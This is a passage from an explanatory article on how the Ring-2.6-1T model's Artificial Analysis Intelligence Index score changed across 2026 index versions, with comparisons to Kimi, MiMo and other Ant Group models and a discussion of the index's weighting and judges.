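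Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop, but several causes are plausible. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, the model may give less weight to a small condition in the prompt. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, because a reward for a correct final answer or working code doesn't reward keeping to a word count. The software may also have failed to separate the reasoning from the answer, in which case the scoring program would count the words in both and fail the model even when its answer followed the instruction. Reading a few dozen failed answers would be enough to show whether this happened. Running the test again at both reasoning levels would show whether longer reasoning makes the problem worse.

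In the meantime, the result matters to anyone choosing between the two models, because an agent that produces a file for another program often has to follow exact rules about names and formats. Ling-2.6-1T may be the better choice for that kind of work, as well as the quicker one.

### Why 38.5 became 17

Ring-2.6-1T's index score fell from 38.5 to 30.6 by July and to 17 by late September, although the weights were the same. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Other models from the same spring lost points too:

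| Index version | In use, 2026 | Ring-2.6-1T | Kimi K2.6 | MiMo-V2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 38.5 | 54 | 54 |
| 4.1 | June to August | 30.6 | 43 | 42 |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September to October | 17 | 27 | 26 |

The last figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from the hosting company Doubleword, and the last for MiMo-V2.5 Pro from Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis replaces a test when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In June, it replaced Tau2-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard with newer tests and dropped IFBench. In September, it also removed GPQA Diamond, calling it an exceptional test that models had now saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These changes removed the two tests on which Ring-2.6-1T scored highest. GPQA Diamond had accounted for 5.1 of the model's 30.6 points in version 4.1.

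The newer tests are also much harder. In version 4.3, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR make up 25% of the index, and Ring-2.6-1T's earlier scores on them would supply about 9 of its 17 points. The other 8 points come from the remaining 75% of the index, where the model averages only about 10%. That portion includes AA-Briefcase, which uses projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of source files. It also includes AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks span several business applications and score zero if the model breaks a rule.

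Changes in the tests can move two scores in opposite directions. Between LLMBase's June and July pages, Ring-2.6-1T's overall score fell by 7.9 points and its coding score rose by 9.5, although the seven individual test results are the same on both pages.

Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared. Ling 3.1 Flash, a newer Ant Group model, scored 41 in October, only slightly above Ring-2.6-1T's original 38.5, but Ring-2.6-1T scores 17 on the same version. The same problem affects every model on the index. In August, Willison (2026) called a small model "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By November, the same model scored 20 on version 5 because the scale had changed.

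Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, records the date and version of each score and shows scores from different versions separately. Readers can apply the same rule to any published index score and ignore those without a version or date.

### Objections to the index

A single score hides large differences between test results, and it depends on how the tests are weighted. The unweighted average of Ring-2.6-1T's seven listed results is 53.8, well above its index score of 38.5. Both numbers are useful only for comparing models run on the same tests. They don't measure what share of a wider range of work the model can do.

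Artificial Analysis describes its index as primarily text-based and in English, so it is a poor measure of the model's Chinese. The focus on English could put Ant Group's model at a disadvantage, though models from Moonshot and Xiaomi, which are also Chinese companies, scored more than 15 points higher.

AI judges are a more serious concern. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis made Gemini 3.1 Pro the judge for GDPval-AA, a test which also scored that model. Version 4.1 replaced the single judge with a panel of three models. Any bias towards Gemini could have widened its lead over Ring-2.6-1T, but probably not by much. GDPval-AA counts for 20% of version 4.1, so an unfair 10-point advantage on it would add 2 points to the index. The gap is just as wide on Terminal-Bench Hard, which uses automatic checks.

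Developers can also train on tests whose questions are public. This would usually raise scores, so it can't explain a low one, but it may have helped some rivals more than Ring-2.6-1T. Artificial Analysis responded by raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% of its index in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. Ring-2.6-1T still trailed Kimi K2.6, with 71% of its score in version 4.0 and 63% in version 4.3.

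Ant Group cited the index when it announced Ling-2.6-flash in April, presenting that model's score of 26 as evidence of its efficiency. Raschka treats the index as a broad check on a release, and warns that a difference in scores isn't enough to tell which design choice caused it. The index therefore can't be used to judge Ring-2.6-1T's new attention mechanism or KPop.

### Where the model stands now

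On version 4.0, Ring-2.6-1T was about a year behind the best proprietary models. It scored 38.5, slightly above the 35 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the highest-scoring model in April 2025. It scored well below the leading open-weight and proprietary models released in the same spring as Ring-2.6-1T.

Its position has since become weaker, including within Ant Group's own range. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave these scores on version 4.3.2:

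| Ant Group model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 41 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 20 |
| Ring-2.6-1T | 17 |
| Ling-2.6-1T | 17 (estimate) |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 11 |

Two smaller models with newer training scored higher than Ring-2.6-1T. Ling 3.1 Flash scored more than twice as high with little more than half the parameters. OpenRouter lists 25 billion of its parameters as active, 40% of Ring-2.6-1T's active count. Ling 3.0 Flash, with about an eighth of Ring-2.6-1T's parameters, scored 3 points higher than Ring-2.6-1T.

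Some of Ling 3.1 Flash's lead may come from doing more work on each task. Its price per token is far lower than Ring-2.6-1T's, but Artificial Analysis lists a cost of $1.01 for it and $0.29 for Ring-2.6-1T, apparently the average for one index task. Ling 3.1 Flash must therefore read or write many more tokens per task.

The score for Ling-2.6-1T, the instant model, is only an estimate, so its tie with Ring-2.6-1T doesn't show that reasoning had stopped helping. In late September, Artificial Analysis estimated Ling 3.0 Flash at 25 and Ling 3.0 Tiny at 15. In October, their scores were 20 and 11, while Ring-2.6-1T's stayed at 17.

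Other models had moved further ahead by September, when version 4.3 came out. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the best open-weight models, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash with 42. Ant Group's Ling 3.1 Flash came close to that level a month later, so the company's newer work is competitive with other open models, although Ring-2.6-1T is not.

Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 at the end of October. In late November, its list no longer included Ring-2.6-1T and showed no version 5 scores for any other inclusionAI model.
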